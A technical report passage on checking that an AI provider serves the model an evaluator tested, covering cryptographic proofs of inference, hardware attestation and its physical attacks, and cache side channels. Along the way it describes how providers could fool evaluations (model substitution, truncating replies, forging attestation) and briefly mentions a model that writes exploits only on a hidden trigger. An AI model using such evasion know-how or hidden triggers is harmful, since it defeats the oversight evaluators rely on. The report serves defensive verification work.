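One defence is to give customers a receipt with every reply, as IMMACULATE does with its commitments. A customer whose receipt is missing from the log can then expose the omission, but only if customers keep their receipts and somebody compares them with the log. The checker could also compare the number of logged tokens with the number billed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying AI systems, mentions a session on logging requests and replies securely and completely, so researchers were still working on this problem.

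The provider also shouldn't be free to choose the seeds. Suppose a cheaper model answers "Yes" where the genuine model would do so 30% of the time. The provider would need to try about three seeds, on average, to find one that makes the genuine model answer "Yes" too. This quickly becomes impractical for longer replies, but many benchmarks ask for a single letter or word. The customer can prevent it by setting the seed.

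### Small samples and mixed batches

The earlier formula for the number of test queries also gives the number of replies to recompute. In *IMMACULATE*'s example, a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor has a 1% chance of detecting each cheat, so the auditor needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of flagging at least one. To protect honest providers, the proposed rule allows three flags a day, which reduces the daily chance of catching this provider to about 35%. A month of daily audits would still almost certainly catch it. If it cheated on only 1% of requests, the same rule would catch it about once in ten years. Substituting a smaller model is much easier to detect. Even at the lowest detection rate in the table, doing so on 1% of requests would produce about 13 flags a day.

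A random sample of all traffic can also miss the replies that matter most to an evaluator. If the provider altered all 500 replies in an evaluation and nothing else, a sample of 1,000 from a log of a million would miss all of them about 60% of the time. The evaluator should ask the checker to recompute all 500. Even at 10,000 tokens each, this would probably cost tens of dollars at most for an open-weight model.

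A batch can pass even if some of its replies are wrong. If one of 20 Llama 3.1 8B replies, each 500 tokens long, came from a 4-bit version, that reply's average Token-DiFR score would be about 0.04, which would raise the batch average by only 0.002. Using an 8-bit cache for every reply would raise the batch average by about 0.01, and detecting even that takes thousands of tokens. An evaluator who relies on one particular reply therefore needs a separate result for it, which is possible for a 10,000-token transcript but not for a one-word answer.

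## Cryptographic proofs of which model replied

Outsiders can't recompute a closed model's replies because they don't have the weights. The provider can instead supply a *proof of inference*, a file showing that a reply follows from one particular set of weights. Producing the proof takes a large extra calculation after the reply, but anyone can check it on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights.

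### Commit to the weights, then prove each reply

The procedure has three steps:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. Like the commitment to a log, it fits only one set of data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
2. The provider answers a request, then computes a proof from the weights, the prompt and the reply.
3. The customer or evaluator runs a small program, the *verifier*, on the commitment, prompt, reply and proof. The program accepts or rejects.

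Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists four properties that a proof of which model replied should have. An honest provider's proof passes (*completeness*). A dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of forging a passing proof of a false claim (*soundness*). The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim (*zero knowledge*). Checking the proof also takes far less work than the original computation.

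### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

The last property may seem impossible, since checking a calculation normally means doing it again. But most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and there is a cheap random check for that, known as Freivalds' algorithm. Suppose the provider multiplies an input $A$ by weights $W$ and claims that the product is $C$:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

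The checker picks two random numbers, say $r=(5,7)$, and multiplies $C$ by them to get $(62,134)$. It then multiplies $W$ by $r$ to get $(10,26)$, and $A$ by that result to get $(62,134)$ again. The two answers match because $C$ is the correct product. If the provider had put 13 in the bottom right corner of $C$, the first answer would have been $(62,141)$. That error would go undetected only if the second random number were zero. If the checker draws each number from two billion possibilities, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most one in two billion.

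The check isn't worthwhile for matrices this small, because it takes 12 multiplications and the product only 8. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer.

The provider has to fix $C$ before it learns $r$. If it knew $r$ would be $(5,7)$, it could change the bottom row of $C$ from $(10,12)$ to $(17,7)$ and still get 134. Proof systems usually compute the random numbers by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far, so the provider doesn't have to exchange messages with every checker. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. A provider can still retry with slightly different data until it gets numbers that let a false result pass, so the chance of success on each try has to be extremely small.

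The checker in this example also needed $W$, which a closed developer wants to hide. In a proof system, the provider instead supplies the few combined values that the check uses, with evidence that they agree with the commitment. Even these values reveal some information about the weights. A checker who learns that $W$ turns $(5,7)$ into $(10,26)$ and $(1,1)$ into $(2,4)$ can solve for all four weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that doesn't mask such values and estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. A zero-knowledge system mixes in random numbers so that the values it reveals carry no information about the weights.

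Solberg's prover covers a whole model by working backwards from the reply to the prompt, one layer at a time. For steps other than multiplication, it shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Checking a proof takes fairly little computation, but producing one takes a lot, because the provider has to commit to the intermediate values. A model with 32 billion weights produces about 600 billion of these values for one text of 16,384 tokens.

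The two sides of such a check must also match exactly, but floating-point rounding could make an honest provider's two answers differ slightly. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers first, which makes evaluation harder.

### FlashProve

Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. On 2 November 2026 it released one called FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on a third party's 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, meaning that it uses only some of its weights (about 17 billion) for each token.

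In measurements reported by Help Net Security, FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100, a data-centre GPU. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, without a GPU. Before the first proof, the provider spends about 39 minutes computing the commitment, and it must compute a new one after roughly 16 million requests.

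The figure of 110 tokens per second is easy to misread because the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. The other tokens in the window were input, Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. The researchers also tried checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in speed, so the one-token default isn't a serious handicap. But a customer has to make sure that the proof covers the whole reply.

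Proving took roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM needed to process the same prompts. The multiple would probably be smaller for a request with a long answer, because writing a reply usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure for an older system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same number of tokens. The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model, but it hasn't published its code.

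The team proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. It also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two gave the same result on every test proof. However, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the cryptographic proofs has no formal guarantee. A bug in it shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

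Anthropic calls FlashProve a research prototype, and it has several limits besides cost:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, counting both prompt and reply.
- It works only with mixture-of-experts models.
- It proves an integer version of the model, with no random sampling.
- It hides the weights but not the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers.
- An observer might learn something about the weights by timing how long proofs take.

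### What happens on a production endpoint

Commercial endpoints normally use floating-point arithmetic and sample at random, so their replies differ from the integer model's. Ticong reports a test on 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software, none of which matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The researchers only scored these replies and didn't run the full proof on them, but all 192 honest replies would have failed the strict rule.

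The rate of disagreement on single tokens makes this result less surprising. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit version disagreed on the top token at 6.8% of positions in one set of Wikipedia text and 9.4% in another. If each token in a 100-token reply had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, the whole reply would match less than once in 1,000 attempts. A model's top tokens may have higher probabilities in its own text than in Wikipedia's, so the real match rate could be higher, but long replies would still rarely match.

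FlashProve has a more flexible policy that accepts tokens other than the top choice within set limits. The proof that a reply meets those limits is exact, but it shows only that the text is plausible enough under the committed model, so the reply could still have come from somewhere else. To determine the test's power to detect a substitute, an evaluator would need to measure how often text from a 4-bit copy or a slightly retrained version also passes.

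Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one. In a cybersecurity test, a provider could therefore remove an exploit from the end of an answer and still supply a valid proof. The evaluator should check separately that each reply ended naturally.

Generating proofs for an evaluation would be practical. For 500 requests of 1,024 tokens each, one H100 could generate the proofs in about 80 minutes, and they would take up 9.4 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time, with 24 threads working on each, would take 2.4 hours. But a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so checking 24 proofs at once, with one thread each, would take about seven minutes if the computer had enough memory. To prove every customer's request, however, a provider would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one that now processes prompts.

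The calculation also happens after the reply is sent, so a customer may act on an altered answer before the check fails (Exame, *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta*, 2026). This matters less to an evaluator, who can wait for the proofs before publishing a score. But no commercial Claude service offers these proofs, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to add them.

### Serving the model that the proof covers

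A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to everyone. Solberg built Sable for this purpose. Sable's proofs cover every token of the reply, the point at which the reply stops, and the random sampling, whose seed depends on a number from the customer. A provider therefore can't cut a reply short or resample until it gets a convenient answer.

On one workstation-class GPU, Sable proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents. Across his tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. That multiple is lower than FlashProve's, but the two systems use different baselines. After adjusting for the number of tokens and active weights, Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long as Sable on ordinary models and is 6 to 11 times faster on a mixture of experts. This concession is fairly credible because Sable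 is Solberg's own system.

The integer version is almost as fast for a single user, but it behaves differently from the 16-bit version. On Wikipedia text, the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models lost at most 1.7 points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On the mathematics test, one of them began 527 of 1,319 answers with step-by-step working, compared with 92 for its 16-bit version. An evaluator would have to test the integer version separately, and the results would apply only to customers who received it.

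Sable's proofs are also large, at 110 to 500 megabytes each. For 500 requests of 4,096 tokens, an evaluator would pay about $32 and download about 70 gigabytes, which is reasonable for an audit of an open-weight model. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so a developer that published thousands of them for a closed model would risk revealing its weights.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also proves every generated token, and uses zero-knowledge proofs. The system handles GPT-2, a small model from 2019, at about 174 tokens per minute and Google's Gemma 3 at about 86. Checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds, much less than for FlashProve or Sable. The paper reports no significant loss of accuracy. At the Gemma speed, 500 replies of 1,000 tokens would take about four days, although spreading the work over several machines raised the system's throughput to 1,855 tokens per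 minute.

### Allowing for ordinary rounding

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the production software unchanged and proving that its floating-point results are close enough. It would also cover hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning, which FlashProve doesn't. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, not a new version of Anthropic's system, and others need to confirm its figures.

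The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and records intermediate results as the model replies. A hash then selects random blocks of the computation, and the provider proves that each is correct to within a set tolerance for rounding error. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks fell outside the tolerance.

The proof tolerates a certain share of bad blocks. As with test queries, $k$ random samples all miss a bad share $\sigma$ with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $k=105$, this probability is $2^{-105}$. Song assumes a provider that can retry the hash up to $2^{64}$ times, which gives it about a $2^{-41}$ chance of succeeding. This protects very well against a provider that gets half or more of the computation wrong, but the proof guarantees nothing below that threshold. By default, a provider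 can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, in every reply and still pass.

Song argues that the common ways to save money would exceed the threshold. Substituting a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong, and so does lowering precision under the way he counts costs. His argument seems plausible for a discount host. But an evaluator also has to worry about a provider that wants to look safe, which may need to change only the token containing a multiple-choice answer. After a long chain of reasoning, one token is far below any of the proposed thresholds. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples in each of three pools instead of 105, which increases the proving work by a factor of about 6.6.

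Even for a model with only 0.6 billion weights, proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving about 1% of replies. He has not yet finished showing that the faster version of his system keeps everything secret.

| System | What a valid proof establishes | Reported cost of proving | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | By default, one token is the integer model's top choice after the preceding text | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of prompt processing | Hides the weights but not the architecture |
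| DeepProve | Every generated token follows from the model | About 86 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 | Uses zero-knowledge proofs |
| Sable | The whole reply follows exactly from the integer model, including sampling and stopping | 41 to 50 times the time to compute the same tokens | Reveals the weights after about 19,000 proofs |
| FlashProve-Next | Less than a set share of the computation and tokens is wrong, by default half | About 103 times the time to generate a reply, on a very small model | Aims to hide weights, prompts and architecture, but the work is unfinished |

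### What a valid proof leaves open

A provider could commit to a small, cheap model, advertise it as model X, and attach a valid proof to every reply. Ticong therefore advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party, not from the service they are checking. If the model is open-weight, an evaluator can download the weights, recompute Sable's commitment, and check that the two match. If it is closed, outsiders depend on the developer for the correct commitment. Even a commitment to a huge model can be misleading. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which hidden weights contain so many zeros or simple patterns that a nominally large model does very little computation.

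Even without knowing who trained a model, an evaluator can publish commitment K beside the model's score if every test reply came with a valid proof for K. A customer whose replies also come with valid proofs for K then knows that they came from the weights the evaluator tested. If the developer retrains the model even slightly, the commitment changes, and customers can see that the old score may no longer apply. The new commitment doesn't show whether the change was trivial or removed the model's safety training.

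This comparison works only if customers get proofs too. Otherwise the two-worlds argument still applies, because a provider could prove its replies to tests and send everyone else unproved replies from a cheaper model. If ordinary customers picked 300 of their replies at random, asked for proofs afterwards and received valid ones for all of them, then by the earlier $3/n$ rule the provider could have substituted at most about 1% of such replies.

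When a request is refused, proofs could also help an evaluator distinguish a cautious model from a capable one behind a filter. If the refusal comes with a valid strict proof, the model itself refused. A refusal from a separate filter wouldn't have one, because the committed weights didn't produce it. However, a missing proof could also mean that the provider's software had failed.

None of the four systems gives information about how a model would reply to prompts that nobody has sent. If a model writes exploits only when a prompt contains a rare trigger, every harmless reply in the evaluation can have a valid proof, and so can the first exploit a customer receives.

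## Hardware attestation of the serving stack

Many server chips can sign a report of the software they have loaded, which a host can use to show an evaluator what is running. The host runs its software in a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a hardware-protected area meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. In *remote attestation*, the evaluator requests the signed report before sending any questions. Unlike FlashProve or Sable, this works with ordinary inference software, including its rounding errors and random sampling. But the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, to some extent, whoever has physical control of the machine.

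### One attested session

Suppose host A offers an attested endpoint for the open-weight model X, and the evaluator wants to send it 500 coding questions. The host runs X in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

As the virtual machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next piece before handing over control, from the firmware up to the inference program. This is *measured boot*. A common method combines the hashes into one running value, the *measurement*:

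$$m_{\text{new}} = H(m_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{next piece})),$$

where $H$ is a hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. Software can add to the measurement but can't set it, so the host can't feasibly produce the official software's measurement without loading that software in the right order. Without measured boot, the host could start an altered operating system and report the official one's hash.

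Measured boot doesn't always cover the disk. On the test endpoint Cai and colleagues built, it covered the core of the operating system, its start-up files and its start-up options. They added a program to the start-up files to check the disk. Otherwise, a host could replace the inference program on the disk without changing the measurement.

The weights are usually loaded after the machine starts because they are too large to include in the measured software. The inference program therefore has to hash the weights file and add the hash to the attestation report. Otherwise, the host could run the official software with a cheaper model. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as X and calculate its expected hash. For a closed model, outsiders can check only that the same name always goes with the same hash. The program also has to hash the host's system prompt, chat template and default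 settings, or the host could change them unnoticed.

Next, the inference program creates an encryption key pair inside the protected memory. The public key goes into the report, and the private key never leaves that memory. The evaluator uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. If the report didn't contain this key, or if the connection ended at a load balancer in front of the TEE, the host could use one genuine machine to produce valid reports and answer the evaluator's questions on another.

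The evaluator also sends a *nonce*, a random number used only once, for the chip to include. Without it, the host could replay an old report, perhaps from a software version whose private key has since leaked. The processor then signs everything together:

$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m,\ h,\ k,\ n),$$

where $m$ is the measurement, $h$ the hash of the weights, $k$ the public key and $n$ the nonce.

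The signature is useful only if it comes from a real chip. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys. If the evaluator didn't check the certificate, the host could invent a key and sign any report with it. The signing key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, so the evaluator can reject versions with known security holes.

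Most of the model's computation runs on a GPU, which needs its own report. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes how recent NVIDIA chips set aside a protected region of GPU memory. The processor encrypts the weights and prompts before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them only after its secure components have verified the environment. Without a GPU report, the protected virtual machine might be passing everything to an ordinary GPU, whose memory the host could read or change.

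Finally, the evaluator compares the measurement with a published value. Somebody has to establish which software produces that string of characters, or the evaluator will know only that the host is running some fixed software, not which software. The best way is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets the same file and therefore the same measurement. Not every evaluator has to compile the code, since one person who gets a different result and publishes it can expose a false measurement.

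If all these checks pass, the script can send its questions. It has to repeat the checks whenever it connects to a different machine, because each machine has its own keys. The checks are much more sensitive than a statistical test, since an 8-bit copy of the weights, which most tests on text fail to detect, has a completely different hash. But the hash doesn't show how much the difference matters, and a harmless conversion to another file format would change it just as much.

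### An audit that keeps both sides' secrets

A TEE can also hide the evaluator's questions from the developer, and the developer's weights from the evaluator. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for this at the University of Cambridge:

1. The TEE starts from public software, creates its keys and publishes a report.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then sends encrypted weights, and the auditor sends an encrypted test set and the code that runs the test.
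3. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test in a sandbox (a closed-off area from which neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system) and produces one overall result.
4. The TEE signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the weights, test set and code. The statement goes into a public log.
5. Customers connect to a TEE that refuses to start unless its weights have the hash in the log. With each reply, they get a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply.

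Step 5 matters most for the two-worlds problem. A customer who checks these statements knows that the replies come from the audited weights, so the developer can't pass the audit with one model and serve that customer another.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processors without a GPU. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests: general knowledge, summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages. The GPU in the last column ran the 16-bit version.

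| | In the enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave hardly affected speed, but it roughly doubled the price because it needed a larger machine, part of which it couldn't use. At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The total they report, 21.7 times, is for the ordinary processor without the enclave. An evaluation with 500 replies of 10,000 tokens each would take a month and cost $290 in the enclave, compared with seven hours and $6 on the GPU. The researchers thought a protected GPU could reduce the overhead to as little as five times the cost of normal inference.

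They attribute the lower knowledge score to the 4-bit weights and a shorter context window. To link the smaller model to the original, they had a TEE compress the model and sign the hashes of both versions. They suggest that a developer could then serve the full model and treat an audit of the 4-bit version as a valid approximation. This claims too much for the audit, because the signed statement proves where the 4-bit version came from, not that it behaves like the original. Kadadekar found small models that refused far fewer harmful requests after compression to 4 bits.

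Returning only a single overall result makes it hard for the auditor's code to smuggle out the weights, but it also prevents the auditor from reading the replies to find out whether the model failed a task or the grader misread the answer. In the prototype, Amazon made the security hardware and also owned the machines, so its customers had no separate chip maker to rely on.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

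OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with private data, tested the idea in a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), using an NVIDIA H100 in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot as a rehearsal. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The session lasted 28 minutes; computation took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

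In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced a test with real secrets. AVERI, a non-profit research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute had evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their prompts. AVERI's prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies to their prompts.

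Both sides used OpenMined's software, PySyft, to approve all the code before it ran. Either side could black out secret parts of its code if those parts called only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out. Whoever rented the machine could switch it off but had no other special powers.

Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of this design in three ways. AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected, because rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't exactly reproduce the builds of Google's protected operating system, because the builds include private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI's prompts were safer than in an ordinary API request, but AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal, since Google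 also developed the model, owned the machine and wrote some of the uninspected code.

Evaluators benefit mainly because they can reuse their questions, which stay unseen if the TEE works as intended. However, the procedure Trask and colleagues describe doesn't verify that the weights in the TEE are the ones that serve Google's customers. Google knew this deployment was for a test, and a less honest developer could have loaded a safer model for it. The evaluator would need to see the same hash in reports from the public endpoint.

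Other groups are working on similar arrangements. NIST is collaborating with OpenMined on secure evaluations. The company Tinfoil (2026) has worked with Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, on a design in which an auditor supplies the test and a developer supplies the weights. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck for such projects, so hardware may not be what holds them back.

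### What protection costs on a GPU

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead of a TEE by serving the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a single H100 with and without protection.

| | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, one request at a time | 117 tokens per second | 99 tokens per second | 15% lower |
| Throughput, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens per second | 943 tokens per second | 3% lower |
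| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |

They argue that the 3% figure matters most to a provider, because commercial servers handle many requests together and charge by the token. That's fair, but the server in this test seems to have been slow even without a TEE. Sixty-four simultaneous requests produced only about eight times the throughput of one, which is low for this GPU and a model this small. Some other bottleneck may have hidden part of the TEE's overhead. Even so, a loss of 3% or 15% is tiny compared with the overhead of cryptographic proofs.

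Newer figures are similar but mostly come from companies or researchers describing their own systems. NVIDIA advertises inference at "up to 98%" of unprotected performance, which is a best case. *Double Blind Evals* gives an overhead of less than 5%, but takes the number from a 2023 NVIDIA article. *EnclaveX* (2026), which combines Intel's TDX with NVIDIA's H200, describes its overhead as negligible.

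These numbers may not apply to the largest models, whose weights take up terabytes and must be spread over many GPUs. Each connection between chips also needs protection. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected H100s couldn't yet work together on one model. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described existing systems as typically unsuitable for serving the most powerful models at scale. NVIDIA now advertises its technology for models of any size. An independent measurement on a model with terabytes of weights would be more useful to evaluators than another on a single GPU.

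Hardware support also varies. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 notes that Google's TPUs don't yet offer this kind of protection. Anthropic serves Claude partly on TPUs, so it probably couldn't yet offer the same attestation for every request.

### Anthropic's design

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a way to get some of the benefits of confidential computing on chips that don't fully support it. Anthropic developed the design with Pattern Labs, a security company, to protect its weights from theft and its users' data from exposure.

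Most of the inference software stays outside the protected part, so engineers can change it often. Only a small program called the *loader*, which runs in a separate virtual machine, can decrypt prompts and weights for the chip. The loader accepts only programs signed by an internal server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. A security chip, the trusted platform module, measures the loader as it starts. A *keyserver* then compares this measurement with the expected one and releases the decryption keys only if they match.

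The design still relies on the cloud companies to secure their buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. It also does little for an outside evaluator, because Anthropic would run the keyserver that determines which software is trusted. The company is exploring designs in which other parties check the code and run their own keyservers. An evaluator in that role could withhold the key from any version of the code it hadn't approved. Anthropic calls the publication a sketch of early research and hasn't committed to offering any of this to customers.

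### What customers can check today

Several smaller companies already sell attested inference on open-weight models. *Is private inference real yet?*, an audit of such services from May 2026, found that they differed greatly in what an outsider could verify.

NEAR AI did relatively well, getting the same "Stage 1" rating as Tinfoil. It records every change to its software's hash on a public blockchain, and the client program the auditor used refuses to connect after a change until somebody has reviewed and approved the new version.

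RedPill got the lower "Stage 0" for two sets of models. The first set, from the company Phala, ran on development versions of the software whose start-up script let the operator log in remotely. The measurement included the script, so the reports were accurate, but a customer who checked only that they were valid would have missed the problem. For the second set, which RedPill offered through another company, Chutes, the attestation included neither a GPU report nor a hash of the software configuration. A customer could therefore confirm that there was a TEE but could learn very little about what it was running.

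Apple has a larger system, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for its devices. Schnabl and colleagues cite it as a precedent for letting anyone inspect the software, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists it as a customer for protected GPUs. Apple's system shows that a large company can offer attestation to ordinary users, but it serves Apple's own features and isn't a general API, so an evaluator couldn't use it to test model X.

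### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

A TEE is meant to protect against the machine's owner, but the owner can open the case. Researchers showed in 2025 that this physical access is a serious weakness.

Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers in Belgium and Britain, defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections on servers that use DDR4, an older type of memory. It required brief physical access and about $50 of equipment. It also bypassed AMD's firmware update against BadRAM, an earlier memory attack.

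TEE.fail, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. It also required physical access, and the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers extracted secret signing keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems and used them to forge attestation reports. NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the server's CPU, so they could also make an AI workload appear protected when it wasn't.

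Intel and AMD told both groups that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans to fix TEE.fail. This position is reasonable for a company whose customers worry about hackers and curious cloud employees, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator who suspects the machine's owner. Someone who steals a signing key can also sign false reports for other computers until the manufacturer revokes the certificate.

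### Who would have to cheat

Cai and colleagues regard TEEs as the strongest available defence against substitution, because a provider can't get around them by recognising test questions or mixing in a cheaper model. They acknowledge that the evaluator must then trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Whether that is an improvement depends on who has a motive to deceive the evaluator and what they control.

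A discount host that rents servers from a large cloud company may want to save money by serving 4-bit weights. Because it can't open the machines, it could forge an attestation report only by finding a flaw in the software or persuading someone at the cloud company to help. Neither seems worthwhile for a modest saving on GPU time, so attestation is probably the best evidence an evaluator can get about this host at a reasonable price.

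The evidence is weaker when a developer runs a model in its own data centre and wants the model to look safe. The developer has the machines, employs skilled engineers and may have billions of dollars at stake, so an attack's $1,000 cost would do little to deter it. The *AViD Workshop 2026* account suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. An evaluator could also ask the developer to run the test on a third company's machines, but this would show nothing about the machines that serve customers.

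Hardware attestation is hardest to rely on when governments want to check each other's AI projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features in chips as one of six possible layers of verification, alongside external sensors and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think these features could reveal more than any other layer about how chips are being used. But a state might also distrust the company that supplies the chips, and Baker and colleagues expect that this layer could be bypassed until research makes substantial progress.

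One partial remedy is to run the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that forging the result would require breaking all of them. However, Schnabl and colleagues point out that the weights and test questions would then be in every TEE, and breaking any one of them would expose both.

### What a valid report leaves out

If nobody has tampered with host A's machine and its report passes every check, the report identifies the weights, as a cryptographic proof would. Neither shows how the weights behave, so the evaluator still has to test them.

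The report also covers only the machine at the other end of the connection. As with proofs, host A could serve the genuine model only to customers who ask for a report, and most never will. This would be much harder to hide if the host published its expected measurements and common client programs checked them automatically, as browsers check a website's certificate.

Attested software can also have bugs. The compiler fault that made Claude drop its most likely token in August 2025 could have occurred inside a TEE, and the measurement would have matched the published value because the faulty software was the official version. Similarly, when part of Kimi K2's chat template was missing in vLLM, an evaluator who ran K2 through an attested copy of that software would have had excellent evidence about which weights and code were running, but most of the tool calls would still have failed.

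## Isolation from other tenants, intermediaries and the cloud operator

Few endpoints offer attestation, so most evaluators send their test items through machines and software that other organisations share or control. Other customers on the same machines, a gateway or the cloud operator could interfere. The evaluator should ask whether each could change the results, read the test items or find out that an evaluation is under way.

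| Who | Change the results? | Read the test items? | Notice the evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer of the same API | Hardly | Only by guessing them | Yes, if the questions are public and customers share a cache |
| A customer who runs programs on the same GPU or host | Yes, by exploiting a flaw | Yes, by exploiting a flaw | Yes, by exploiting a flaw |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
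| Cloud operator, without a TEE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the model under test can run commands or browse the web, a sandbox keeps its actions from affecting other systems. The sandbox doesn't protect the model endpoint, which may run on another company's machines.

### Reply times and shared caches

Serving software caches its work on the opening of a prompt, so a prompt that starts the same way as a recent one usually gets a faster reply. If customers share the cache, one of them can send a guessed opening and learn from a fast reply that someone else recently sent it.

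*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) looked for shared caches at 17 providers in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token of the reply. The researchers collected 250 of these times and 250 for entirely new prompts, and compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They reported a shared cache only if the p-value was below one in 100 million. Testing a chat model cost at most $8.44.

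Researchers detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, only an embedding model shared its cache this way. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organisations.

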